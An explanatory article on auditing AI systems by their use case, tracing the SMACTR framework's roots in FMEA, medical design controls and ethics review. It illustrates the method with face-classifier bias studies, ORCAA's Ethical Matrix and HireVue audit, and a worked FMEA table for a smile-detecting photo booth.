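# Auditing an AI system through its use case: from scoping and ethical review to testing

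## What a use-case audit is, and the older practices it draws on

A use-case audit is a check of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that begins with what people will use the system for. Before running any tests, the auditors write down the system's purpose, judge whether it is acceptable, and work out whom the system could harm. They then use their answers to choose the tests. Researchers at Google and at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit of which Google is a partner, published the best-known version, SMACTR, in 2020. They assembled it largely from methods that engineers, device makers, medical researchers and accountants already used.

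A system's use case is what it is for, who operates it, whom it affects and where. Medical regulators use the term "intended use" for much the same thing, and European Union law uses "intended purpose". The model is the trained network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. The application is the whole product around the model, including its data, rules and users. The difference between the model and the application matters to anyone who has to judge the result. *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, gives the example of a supermarket camera that estimates whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. A regulator wants to know how the system makes the estimate and whether a member of staff reviews it before turning the customer away.

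An audit is a structured check of a system, and of how its makers built it, against stated requirements, and it ends in a written finding. The engineering body IEEE, in its standard for software, calls an audit "an independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, plans, specifications and the like. An auditor therefore needs both independence and requirements to check the system against, and both are hard to get with AI. The organisation's own staff carry out an internal audit, and outsiders carry out an external one.

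*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced SMACTR, shows why the use case matters with the example of an algorithm that can identify either cats or tumours. Suppose it gets one picture in twenty wrong at both jobs. A plain accuracy test would give it the same score for each, but the errors have different consequences. A mislabelled cat in a photo album is a nuisance, while a missed tumour may go untreated for months and a false alarm can send a healthy person for a biopsy. Unlike an auditor of the photo album, an auditor at the clinic therefore has to count the two kinds of error separately, test on images from that clinic's own scanners and patients, and find out whether a radiologist looks at the picture before anyone acts.

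The name SMACTR comes from the five stages, which run in this order:

1. In scoping, the auditors fix the purpose of the audit, the use case and the principles to judge it by, and they begin a list of possible harms.
2. In mapping, they find out who built the system and how its parts fit together, and they start ranking the ways it could fail.
3. In artifact collection, they gather the documents on the data, the model and the development process, and chase up whatever is missing.
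4. In testing, they try the system out, concentrating on the failures that ranked highest.
5. In reflection, they compare the results with the principles from scoping and work out with the engineers what to repair, or advise the company to drop the product.

### Failure analysis in aerospace and engineering

The ranking that joins scoping to testing comes from failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA. An engineer lists each way a part of a design can fail, called a failure mode, and traces the consequences from the part to the assembly around it and then to the whole machine. For example, a valve can stick open or stick shut, and these two failure modes have different consequences. The engineer then grades each failure mode by severity, which the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines as the worst injury or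 damage that could ultimately result. Engineers call the analysis FMECA, with a C for criticality, when they also rank the failure modes by how often they expect them to occur.

For hardware, the ranking can rest on arithmetic. The criticality of one failure mode is

C = β × α × λ × t

where λ is the part's failure rate, α is the share of its failures that take this particular form, β is the chance that such a failure leads to the stated consequence, and t is the operating time. Take a relay that fails twice in a million hours. If half of those failures leave it stuck open, and one in ten of those disables the machine, then over a hundred hours C comes to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.000002 × 100, or one in a hundred thousand. The calculation depends on somebody having recorded how relays fail. Where such records do not exist, analysts fall back on judgement, according to the Reliability Analysis Center's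 *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide written under contract to the US military. The same guide has a warning that the ranking numbers are subjective and only good for showing relative severity. An AI model has no catalogue of parts with known failure rates, so an auditor who borrows FMEA for AI mostly borrows the version that runs on judgement.

The Reliability Analysis Center credits NASA with inventing FMEA, but Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates the method to 1949 and notes that authors disagree about both the year and the inventor. If 1949 is right, NASA cannot have invented it, because the agency was founded in 1958. NASA certainly adopted the method. Its *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) was a guide for the Apollo programme, meant to find the hardware that contributed most to unreliability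 and crew danger.

The Department of Defense's 1980 standard for FMEA said that probably the greatest criticism of the method was that it had done little to improve designs, chiefly because people did it too late and in isolation from the designers. The standard told contractors to begin as soon as they had a preliminary design. SMACTR follows that advice by putting the FMEA in the mapping stage, before the tests. But the 1980 standard excluded software, and Raji and colleagues knew of nobody who had used FMEA on the ethical risks of a large commercial AI system. In 2020 this use of FMEA was still a proposal, though the method had a good record in another field.

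AI auditing also borrowed the checklist from aerospace. SMACTR auditors use one during artifact collection to confirm that every expected document exists. Checklists can lead to box-ticking, and the usual remedy is to avoid yes-or-no questions and have engineers describe how they assessed a risk.

### Intended use and design controls in medicine

A tongue depressor is nearly the same piece of wood as a Popsicle stick, but it is a medical device because its declared purpose is to hold down the tongue so that a doctor can see the throat. It falls in the lowest American risk class, while a deep brain implant falls in the highest, and the class determines how strictly the maker must control the design. SMACTR's scoping stage borrows this practice of defining the purpose first and using it to set the degree of scrutiny. Raji and colleagues add that unintended uses carry their own risks, which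 a statement of purpose will not reveal.

Purpose also governs design controls, in which a medical device maker writes down what the device has to do, checks each step of the design against that, and keeps the evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made these controls compulsory in a regulation that took effect in June 1997. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP); Final Rule* (1996) gives the reasons. Officials had studied device recalls between October 1983 and September 1989, and about 44 per cent of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls came from design errors. These affected pacemakers and ventilators as well as patient chair lifts. Rules about manufacturing alone would have missed such errors, because a factory can build a bad design flawlessly. A later study of software-related recalls attributed over 90 per cent of the failures to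 design errors, generally a failure to validate the software before routine production.

The FDA's *Design Control Guidance for Medical Device Manufacturers* (1997) separates verification, checking that a design meets its written specification, from validation, checking that the finished device meets users' needs in its intended use. This meaning of "validation" is perhaps the most useful thing AI auditors could take from medicine. In the guidance's car example, engineers can verify fuel efficiency by testing prototypes on the road, but validating it requires a representative sample of drivers to take production cars out under the specified conditions and find the efficiency adequate. By that standard, a high score on a public test set is closer to verification. Validation would require the people and conditions of the use case, which belongs in SMACTR's testing stage.

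The same guidance describes a risk that designers identified too late. A manufacturer used software to control exposure in a general-purpose x-ray machine. When the design was nearly complete, a risk analysis found several failure modes that could overexpose the patient, so the company had to add an expensive independent timer as a back-up.

Device makers keep all this evidence in a design history file, which they update as they discover new risks. SMACTR's auditors review any such file in the mapping stage. In the reflection stage, they compile an equivalent for the algorithm so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what.

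### Ethics boards, social impact assessment and internal audit

Engineering methods are good for working out what happens if a part breaks, but they help less with a product that works exactly as designed and still does damage. Raji and colleagues compare such a product to a power station that reliably supplies electricity while polluting its surroundings. For harms like that, they turned to two other traditions, both of which inform the scoping stage.

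Hospitals and universities have long had ethics boards that review proposed biomedical studies to protect the rights, safety and well-being of participants. In SMACTR, a similar board reviews the use case before testing begins. A medical board usually knows who the subjects are, because researchers have to enrol them, but an AI system may affect people who never consented and do not know it exists, so its board has to identify them itself.

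Planners use social impact assessment to foresee the unintended consequences, good and bad, of a new development or policy for the communities around it, including effects on their health, property and way of life. In an AI audit, auditors use it to estimate how severe each harm would be, given who it would affect. *Examining the Black Box*, a survey of assessment methods by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, described assessing social effects before a system is used as an established practice in other fields, such as environmental planning, but as new to algorithms and still in need of evidence that it applies to them.

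Finance contributed the role of the internal auditor. When automated accounting systems began to appear in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and audited "around the computer". The Equity Funding Corporation scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, both in the 1970s, pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine those systems directly. Internal auditors in finance now typically have free access to records and staff across the firm. In most industries without heavy regulation, they also base audits on risk. They interview the people who run a process, ask "what could go wrong" at each step, and record the answers in a register. SMACTR uses the same access and interviews in its mapping stage, where auditors question engineers about decisions that may never have been written down.

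Raji and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to this way of working. Critics of governance based only on risk point out that it failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis. A risk register contains only the risks that somebody thought to mention. The insiders who know a process best will name many of them, but insiders also share assumptions. Raji and colleagues responded by adding open "what if" questions to SMACTR and bringing outside experts and members of marginalised groups into the ethical review. They could not show in 2020 whether that was enough.

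The industries these methods come from also work differently from AI companies. Aircraft and device makers set requirements early and document each step, which gives auditors records to check. AI teams revise their models quickly and repeatedly, and often don't write down their requirements.

### What outside audits had found by 2018

Much of the public evidence about harmful AI came from outsiders who tested products already on the market. They borrowed their method from social scientists, who had long sent employers identical job applications under different names to see whether the name changed the employer's response. To test an algorithm, the researcher varies the input and compares the outputs. Journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and reported racial bias.

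Raji and colleagues drew most directly on *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the usual test sets would hide a problem. In IJB-A, a US government face dataset of 500 people, 79.6 per cent had lighter skin and only 4.4 per cent, or 22 people, were darker-skinned women. A system could mislabel all 22 and still score over 95 per cent.

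So they built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the high share of women in their parliaments and for their range of skin types. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers split the scale into the three lighter types and the three darker types. They ran the tests in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that each service labelled wrongly.

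| Service | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's service was almost 94 per cent accurate on this set of faces overall, but it was wrong about one darker-skinned woman in five. Splitting the results by sex alone, or by skin tone alone, shows part of the gap. Only the combination shows that the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3 per cent of the faces and at least 61 per cent of each service's mistakes.

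The pattern held when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately. They did this to check whether photo quality explained the results, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. The South African parliament's pictures were consistent, and its members covered the widest range of skin types. On those 437 faces, Microsoft's service made errors only on darker-skinned women.

The study is good evidence that naming a risk in advance leads to a revealing test. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that every audit of this kind needs a concrete hypothesis, and the researchers had one, built a data set to test it and found the gap. But such a narrow test also limits what anyone can conclude, since finding no gap by sex or skin type would not have ruled out one by age or disability. The researchers also tested models for sale to any developer, with no particular application in view, so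 they could measure how often the services erred but not how much harm an error would do, which depends on whether the label is used to choose an advertisement or to help the police search for a suspect.

They also could not say why the services failed. Like the accountants of the 1950s, they were working around the computer, with only the labels, a confidence score from IBM, and no access to the training data. They wrote that darker skin might itself have caused the errors, or might have been correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in that data.

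Outside auditors can also usually begin only once a product is in use, when it may already have harmed people. Publication did lead to improvements in this case. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. This suggests the companies could have found and reduced the problem before selling the services if they had run the same test.

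Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished models, which companies guard as trade secrets, and they can recommend stopping a launch. But they are less independent than outside auditors because they share an interest with the product team, and Raji and colleagues concede that an internal audit can turn into reputation management. They present it as one of several checks, one that should produce documents outsiders can examine later.

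### Principles without a procedure

Besides independence, the IEEE definition requires a standard to conform to. Raji and colleagues cite a count of at least 63 public and private initiatives that had published AI principles by 2020, typically promising things such as fairness and human control. Critics found the principles vague and close to unenforceable, and the industry had no proven method for putting them into practice. For example, an engineer told to avoid unfair bias could not look up which groups to compare or how large a difference was too large.

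The lack of agreed standards is an obstacle to auditing of any kind. The DRCF said that "an audit without commonly agreed standards cannot provide assurance, only advice". Aircraft makers have a maximum failure probability for critical systems of one in a billion per hour of use, but no comparable standard existed for the fairness of a face classifier.

"Closing the AI Accountability Gap", the paper that introduced the SMACTR framework, proposes that auditors use the principles a company has already declared rather than wait for a common standard. Auditors would list, rank and test for each possible breach of those principles as they would any other failure. This gives them something definite to check a product against before launch, but it also means that the company under audit has written its own standard.

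## The scoping stage and the ethical review of the use case, 2020

In the scoping stage, auditors using SMACTR collect the company's own standards and begin to work out whom a product could hurt. As an example, Raji and colleagues invented Company X, a large consultancy that builds custom AI systems. It has five principles: transparency; justice, fairness and non-discrimination; safety and non-maleficence (avoiding harm); responsibility and accountability; and privacy. These paraphrase the most common principles found in a survey of published AI guidelines, so they roughly match those of real companies.

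The researchers invented two clients. Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc. runs photo booths and wants a camera that takes the picture when it detects a smile. The other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, similar to those that real child welfare agencies have used on reports of suspected abuse. Because both clients are fictional, the examples can show how to carry out an audit but not whether such audits work. The researchers published a full worked example, with templates for most of the documents, only for the photo booth, and discussed the harder case in outline.

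### What the auditors read and look up

The product team has to supply two documents. The first is a declaration or confirmation of the ethical objectives, standards and principles that apply to the project. The second is either a product requirements document, which sets out what the product has to do, or the proposal from the project's initial planning. The auditors use these to establish why the client wants the system and what effect it should have.

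This takes a good deal of cooperation from the company. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a paper on auditing a social media platform from outside, notes that SMACTR assumes access to the company's design documents, engineers and risk assessments. Outside auditors who have only part of a platform's code, as in that audit, cannot ask anyone what the product is for.

Next, the auditors map the intended uses. "Detect smiles" is too vague for a use case. For the photo booth, they would want to know whether children use it, whether customers pay first, and whether customers can press a button if the camera does not respond. The child abuse tool could be used in many more ways. Its score could be used to move urgent reports to the top of a pile, or to close cases that no social worker ever reads, and the same error would do different harm depending on the use.

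The auditors also look for similar systems already in use within the company, at competitors or in neighbouring industries. In early 2020, auditors of a smile detection system could consult *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), which tested services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities, with ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each. Microsoft's service classified about 80 per cent of the pictures correctly, Amazon's about 94 per cent and Clarifai's about 56 per cent. Random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, since half the pictures showed a smile.

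Microsoft's and Amazon's services both did worst on lighter-skinned men, with accuracy 8 to 10 percentage points lower than for their best group. In *Gender Shades*, the services tested hardly ever mislabelled lighter-skinned men, so an auditor who had read only that paper would have expected more errors in other groups. A precedent is therefore most useful when it matches the task as well as the technology. Even the smile results don't cover younger children who might use a photo booth, because the youngest celebrity in the set was 14.

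During scoping, the auditors should hardly interact with the system itself. Raji and colleagues do not explain this rule, but there is a good case for it, because an auditor who has seen a score of 94 per cent will tend to think about the other 6 per cent and may never ask where the photographs go afterwards.

At this stage, the photo booth looks simple, and the researchers foresee little worse than inconvenience, dissatisfaction and the exclusion of some customers. They foresee that a poorly performing model in the child abuse tool could contribute to a child's death or the break-up of a family.

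The later stages of the audit identify more problems with the photo booth. In the mapping stage, the researchers add that the camera will fail people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people, and people from cultures with different ideas about smiling in formal settings. They note the privacy risk of face images only in the testing stage. A careful reviewer could have raised this on the first day, without any testing, because a photo booth photographs faces and privacy was already one of Company X's five principles. The later stages did catch the omission, which is a point in favour of keeping the list of harms open. But the audit is fictional, so the researchers controlled both the omission and the discovery.

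### The ethical review

The auditors write two documents during scoping. In the ethical review of the use case, they first check broadly whether the technology fits the company's principles, then set out who it is likely to affect and how.

This question comes before measuring accuracy because a system can pass a fairness test and still be a bad idea. *Saving Face* gives the example of software that labels faces as male or female. By October 2019, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was half a percentage point or less for Microsoft and Amazon. But a correct label can still reinforce stereotypes, and the software has no category for non-binary people. *Saving Face* concludes that an audit should "begin by questioning the ethical use case of the product itself".

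Raji and colleagues want an internal ethics board to review each proposed project and record its views. They call it essential to include independent experts in the relevant field and members of marginalised groups. Developers build their own assumptions, including political ones, into a system and may not know they hold them, so asking developers to check themselves has limited value. This argument comes from the philosopher Kristen Intemann, who holds that people from marginalised groups often have the experience needed to spot a faulty assumption. With the child abuse tool, for example, a social worker would know how staff treat a score when they are short of time, and a parent who has been investigated would know what a false alarm does to a family, even when the children stay at home.

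After making a preliminary assessment, the reviewers also ask themselves whether they might have reason to regret the decision later. This is partly to guard against motivated cognition, or reasoning that drifts towards the conclusion a person already wants. A manager inclined to approve the child abuse tool might picture the inquiry after a child's death and consider whether the reasons for approval would still sound adequate. The exercise takes almost no effort, but Raji and colleagues report no trial of it, and it does not help with harms the reviewers fail to imagine.

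They also do not say how many seats on the board outsiders should have, who should choose them, or whether the board can block a project. These details seem to matter, because outsiders are best placed to see what insiders miss and later research suggests that companies struggle to involve them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that checks on AI had become more professional and routine. Companies had also begun to involve outsiders, such as users and experts in the relevant field, but these efforts frequently ran into difficulties.

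### The social impact assessment

The other document is the social impact assessment, in which the auditors consider effects on people's health and property and on culture, community, politics and the environment. Raji and colleagues say it should inform the ethical review, so in practice the auditors need at least a draft before the board meets.

The auditors first identify the social, economic and cultural harms that the system could cause in its particular setting, then judge how severe each one would be. Severity depends on how much the setting would amplify the harm. For example, a smile detector that misses a smile in a photo booth delays the customer by a few seconds, but an employer who used the same detector in job interviews could reject an autistic applicant because of a missed smile.

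Both kinds of error are severe for the child abuse tool. False alarms can overwhelm staff and separate families that might have recovered, while a missed case can leave a child injured or dead. Making the tool more sensitive usually means fewer missed cases but more false alarms. Raji and colleagues treat that choice as a question of values that cannot be settled by measuring performance, so someone at Company X has to decide which error the company would rather risk.

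The auditors judge severity in relative terms. Raji and colleagues offer no numerical scale for it, and they leave the assessment of likelihood until the testing stage, when the auditors can see how often the system fails.

### The Ethical Matrix

ORCAA, a consultancy that the mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded in 2016, does much the same work with a grid called the Ethical Matrix, adapted from a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham. O'Neil wrote in *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023), a statement for a US Senate forum, that her firm's audits start with the question "For whom could this fail?"

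The auditors first settle on the use case and list the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects, including the people who build it. Each group gets a row in a table, and a subgroup with different concerns gets its own row. The auditors then describe the system in plain words to representatives of each group and ask how it could fail them, what harm that would do, and how they might benefit if it worked. They use the answers as the columns of the table.

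ORCAA's staff explain the ratings in *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. They judge each risk by how likely it is, how many people it would harm and how badly, and then colour the cell. Red means the group could suffer grave harm or the system would break a hard constraint, such as a law. Yellow means there is some ethical worry, and green means the system meets the group's aims and raises no worries.

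The simplest example is a payments company whose algorithm blocks suspicious transactions and freezes the customer's account. A false alarm is a major problem for the customer and a moderate concern for the company. A missed fraud hurts the company, but honest customers are indifferent to it.

The table below applies the method to the photo booth. Its entries are only illustrative, because a real matrix requires interviews with people from each group.

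| Stakeholder | The camera does not fire | The camera fires at the wrong moment | The company keeps the photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who smile readily | Green: this seldom happens to them | Yellow: they waste a picture | Yellow: strangers might see them |
| Customers who do not smile for photographs, including some autistic people | Red: they cannot use the booth, which may breach disability law | Yellow: they waste a picture | Yellow: strangers might see them |
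| Children and their parents | Yellow: a child may get upset or give up | Yellow: they waste a picture | Red: the law may require a parent's consent |
| Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc. | Yellow: it has to give refunds | Yellow: it has to give refunds | Yellow: a leak would drive customers away |

For the first red cell, the auditors would have to try the booth with people who do not smile on demand. The remedy may have little to do with the model, since Raji and colleagues suggest leaving the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. For the second red cell, the auditors have to find out where the photographs go, who can open them and when the company deletes them, which they cannot learn by testing the model.

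An auditor using the matrix starts from people's concerns, so a concern gets a column even if the company has never promised anything about it. ORCAA's auditors also estimate likelihood immediately, from existing data where they can, instead of waiting for test results as in SMACTR. They then link the grid to the tests, and for language models they want testers to attack the system over at least every red cell. The process in the California State Assembly's slides *Algorithm Audits* (2025) likewise ends with statistical tests and remedies for the main risks.

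The matrix contains only what somebody thought to mention. ORCAA's staff acknowledge that they cannot find a representative for every point of view and that some stakeholders are not obvious at the start, so they keep revising the matrix after the system goes into use.

### A real matrix: HireVue, 2020

In April and May 2020, ORCAA used the matrix to audit HireVue, a company that sells software for assessing job applicants. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use case, the recruitment of early-career candidates. Candidates recorded answers on a webcam and played games, and algorithms scored them in eight areas, such as adaptability. The highest scorers went on to an in-person interview, the lowest scorers were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

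ORCAA interviewed several of HireVue's teams, one of its customers, a fairness researcher and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then asked which concerns, if they came true, would be a "dealbreaker" for somebody. It used the answers to draw up a task list for each main concern.

One of these concerns was that the software might not be able to score every applicant. HireVue already set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a human reviewer because they contained too little to score. When the audit led it to analyse those videos, it found that the rate differed between ethnic groups. The main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue confirmed that its training data included enough short answers and then let the algorithm score them, which closed the gap. This is fairly good evidence that asking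 people about their worries can lead to a test the company had not run, but weaker evidence that the test helped anyone, because ORCAA did not report whether those candidates then did better.

People also raised worries about disability and religion, which were harder to test. Employers often do not collect data on either, so HireVue could not routinely make the comparisons it made for sex, age, race and ethnicity. ORCAA took HireVue's word for how far its remedies had progressed.

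The narrow scope later drew criticism. In January 2021, HireVue quoted ORCAA's finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" in a press release. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that critics accused the company of a publicity stunt because the audit had not covered its whole method of evaluating candidates. HireVue replied that the press release had named the specific scenario and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. HireVue's chief data scientist called that use case representative, but ORCAA had written in its report that it was not necessarily representative and that ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one. Limiting an audit to one use case makes its questions concrete, but a reader of the press release could easily miss how much the audit left out.

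### Principles that a company can rewrite

Because there is no common standard, Company X's auditors judge the photo booth by principles that Company X chose. Raji and colleagues call such principles a "North Star" for the evaluation, but they would also bring outside ethical expectations into the audit. They expect a fixed procedure to give the results authority. They cite surveys suggesting that companies respect a tax audit more, and pay more of what they owe, when the auditors follow an established method. The comparison is limited, because tax auditors apply a law that the taxpayer cannot change.

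A company can amend its principles whenever it likes. Google, where most of SMACTR's creators worked, removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). After that, an internal auditor reviewing a weapons project could follow every step of SMACTR and no longer have a written promise to cite against the project. Outsiders on the review board could still object, but their objection would rest on their own judgement, and the company could more easily set it aside.

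### Deciding at the start or at the end

In SMACTR, the decision whether to go ahead comes in the reflection stage, after the tests. Company X could approve the photo booth once it had dealt with the concerns. It might halt or cancel the child abuse tool pending "further inquiry into the ethics of the use case". This is an odd way to end an audit that began with an ethical review, because the auditors knew during scoping that an error could lead to a child's death or break up a family. By the reflection stage, refusing is much harder because Company X has paid for months of work and its client expects a product.

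One argument for waiting until after the tests to decide is that nobody can judge the team's plan for reducing the risks until the tests show what needs fixing. Raji and colleagues say the decision depends partly on whether the team can carry out that plan. They do not rule out an earlier refusal, but they include no decision point after the review, where a refusal would naturally happen.

*Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft training page, describes a law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around the building. An internal working group at Microsoft reviewed each use separately. It rejected the use at traffic stops because the technology was not mature enough for anyone to contain the harm from its mistakes, and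 the agency dropped the idea. It supported a trial version for the prisons, provided that people kept control of the system, staff were trained, and the agency came back to Microsoft before using it more widely.

The group thus gave two different answers about the same technology for the same customer, and it could refuse the use in traffic stops without building anything. This is Microsoft's own account of one case, so it shows that early refusal is possible but not that it is common. ORCAA's staff would leave such decisions to an organisation's leaders, because they see the auditor's job as locating and measuring problems. Leaders can still refuse a use early if they read the review before they pay for the system. A company could also combine the two approaches, using the review to refuse uses that no test result would make acceptable and waiting for test results on the others.

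### Choosing which systems to review

Raji and colleagues wrote for companies that have already decided to audit a system. They consider the question of which systems to audit, and why, equally important, but leave it to each industry and organisation. They also allow a lighter version of the process where less scrutiny is needed.

When companies can choose whether to be audited, they can easily avoid bad news. O'Neil told The Markup that companies' lawyers worry that an audit will find a problem the company cannot fix, because the company could then no longer claim ignorance. She said this is the most common reason she loses work.

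Microsoft instead requires its employees to report a proposed use for review if it could deny someone an important service such as housing or healthcare, create a significant risk of physical or psychological harm, or seriously restrict human rights. The child abuse screening tool would clearly qualify, but the photo booth probably would not unless someone considered the children who use it. Raji and colleagues included the booth to show that a product that looks harmless can still have problems worth finding before launch.

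Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30 per cent of them concerned agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

Microsoft reviewed several products this way, including Copilot Health, which answers health questions using a person's medical records and data from wearable devices. The reviewers were concerned that it might rely on poor sources or answer without asking for facts the user had left out. For example, someone with calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to a blood clot. A test that only checked whether answers were medically correct could miss this, since an answer can be right about calf pain in general but wrong for that user. Microsoft designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians evaluated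 its helpfulness and safety. The company's account shows that the early list of risks influenced the design, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how far the risks fell.

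## From a list of risks to a choice of tests

By the end of scoping, the photo booth's auditors have a rough list of harms, one of which is that the camera will exclude some customers. In SMACTR's remaining stages, they turn such worries into tests and use the results to make a decision. A good example of exclusion to follow through these stages is the risk that the camera will miss the smiles of people with darker skin.

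### Mapping and the first ranking

In the mapping stage, before running any tests, the auditors list the people involved, map how the team develops the product and outline how its parts fit together. At a consultancy like Company X, they mostly record which engineers and product managers work for the client and what each contributed, so that someone can later trace a decision to a person.

In interviews, the auditors look for decisions that were sensible separately but cause problems together, an idea Raji and colleagues draw from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. For example, one engineer might train the smile detector on photographs of celebrities because those photographs come with smile labels, while another mounts the camera at the height of an adult's face. The booth could then have a detector trained on very few photographs of small children and a camera that captures only the tops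 of their heads, and neither engineer's own tests would reveal the problem.

The auditors also begin the FMEA at this stage and rank the risks, so that they can test the worst ones first. This is slightly circular, because a ranking normally needs both severity and likelihood, and SMACTR's auditors estimate likelihood from the tests they choose using the ranking. The first ranking therefore has to be based on severity and what is already known about similar systems. Raji and colleagues tell auditors to collect known problems from published research, technical documents and interviews before they start.

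An auditor today has good reason to rank the risk to darker-skinned customers highly. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) ran two emotion-recognition models on FairFace, a large set of photographs labelled with the race that observers saw. They sampled faces that the models had labelled with a negative emotion, such as anger or sadness, and counted how many were smiling. The share was 23.4 per cent for faces labelled White, 33 per cent for faces labelled Black and 37.7 per cent for faces labelled Southeast Asian. These are shares of the models' negative labels, not of all smiling people, so an auditor cannot use them to estimate how often a booth would miss a smile, but they do suggest that this should be tested.

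Khan and Stinson also checked samples from the two sets of photographs used to train the models. The photographs were supposed to show natural expressions, but 46.5 per cent of one sample and 35.3 per cent of the other looked posed. This is a serious defect if the system has to read faces in the street, but it matters much less in a photo booth, where most customers are posing.

### What the documents show

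In the next stage, artifact collection, the auditors gather the team's documents. If any are missing, the auditors may be able to make the team write them, or can do it themselves. The two most useful documents for choosing tests are the datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from and whom it covers, and the model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups.

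For the photo booth, Raji and colleagues reuse a model card from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), the paper that proposed such cards. It describes a smile detector that researchers trained and tested on separate parts of CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Its error rates were mostly between 4 and 14 per cent. When the detector reported a smile on an older man, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, and it missed more smiles among men than among women. In a booth, a false report of a smile wastes a picture, and a missed smile means the camera doesn't take one.

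The card has no results by skin type, because CelebA has no labels for it. The card's makers list this as a gap and note that other researchers had found skin type to be a source of unequal errors. So the auditors learn that nobody has measured the risk they are following, which is a good reason to test for it.

They also need to know whether the training data covers darker-skinned people well, and here the SMACTR paper contains a mistake. It gives CelebA's faces as 14.2 per cent lighter-skinned and 85.8 per cent darker-skinned, but the table in its cited source, *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), has these figures the other way round. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) likewise found light skin over-represented in CelebAMask-HQ, a dataset drawn from CelebA. One of the remedies that Raji and colleagues suggest is to add more pictures of under-represented people, so a team that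 relied on the SMACTR paper's figures would add lighter-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse.

A shortage of training pictures is a reason to suspect poor performance, but it doesn't prove it. In *Saving Face*, two of the three smile detectors did worst on lighter-skinned men. Auditors still have to run the test, and they may have to take the photographs for it themselves. *Two-Face* (2021), an audit of commercial face recognition systems, could not use two of its datasets to test smile detection because FairFace had no smile labels and everyone in the other set had a neutral expression.

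### An FMEA for the photo booth

The table below shows what an FMEA for the booth might look like once the auditors have read the documents. The grades and limits are illustrative. Severity runs from 1 (a nuisance) to 4 (lasting harm). Likelihood runs from 1 (hardly ever) to 4 (most days). The likelihood grades are first guesses, which the auditors can correct after testing.

| Failure | People affected | Severity | Likelihood | Test chosen | Result that would block launch |
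|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera misses a smile | Customers with darker skin | 3 | 3 | Volunteers of every skin type smile at the booth's own camera in its own lighting | One group's miss rate is more than 5 percentage points above the lowest |
| The camera never fires because the customer does not smile | Some autistic people, and people who keep a straight face in formal photographs | 3 | 3 | Volunteers from these groups use the booth without help | Anyone leaves without a picture |
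| The camera cannot find a small child's face | Children | 2 | 3 | Children of different heights use the booth | Most attempts fail at any height |
| The camera fires before the customer smiles | Older men especially | 1 | 4 | Older men sit in the booth with a neutral expression | More than one sitting in ten wastes a picture |
| An outsider obtains stored photographs | All customers, and children especially | 4 | 1 | A security tester tries to open the files, and an auditor checks when the company deletes them | The tester opens a file, or the company keeps one past its deletion date |
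| The owner uses the smile signal to judge customers' moods | All customers | 2 | 2 | An auditor traces where the signal goes | Anything other than the camera receives it |

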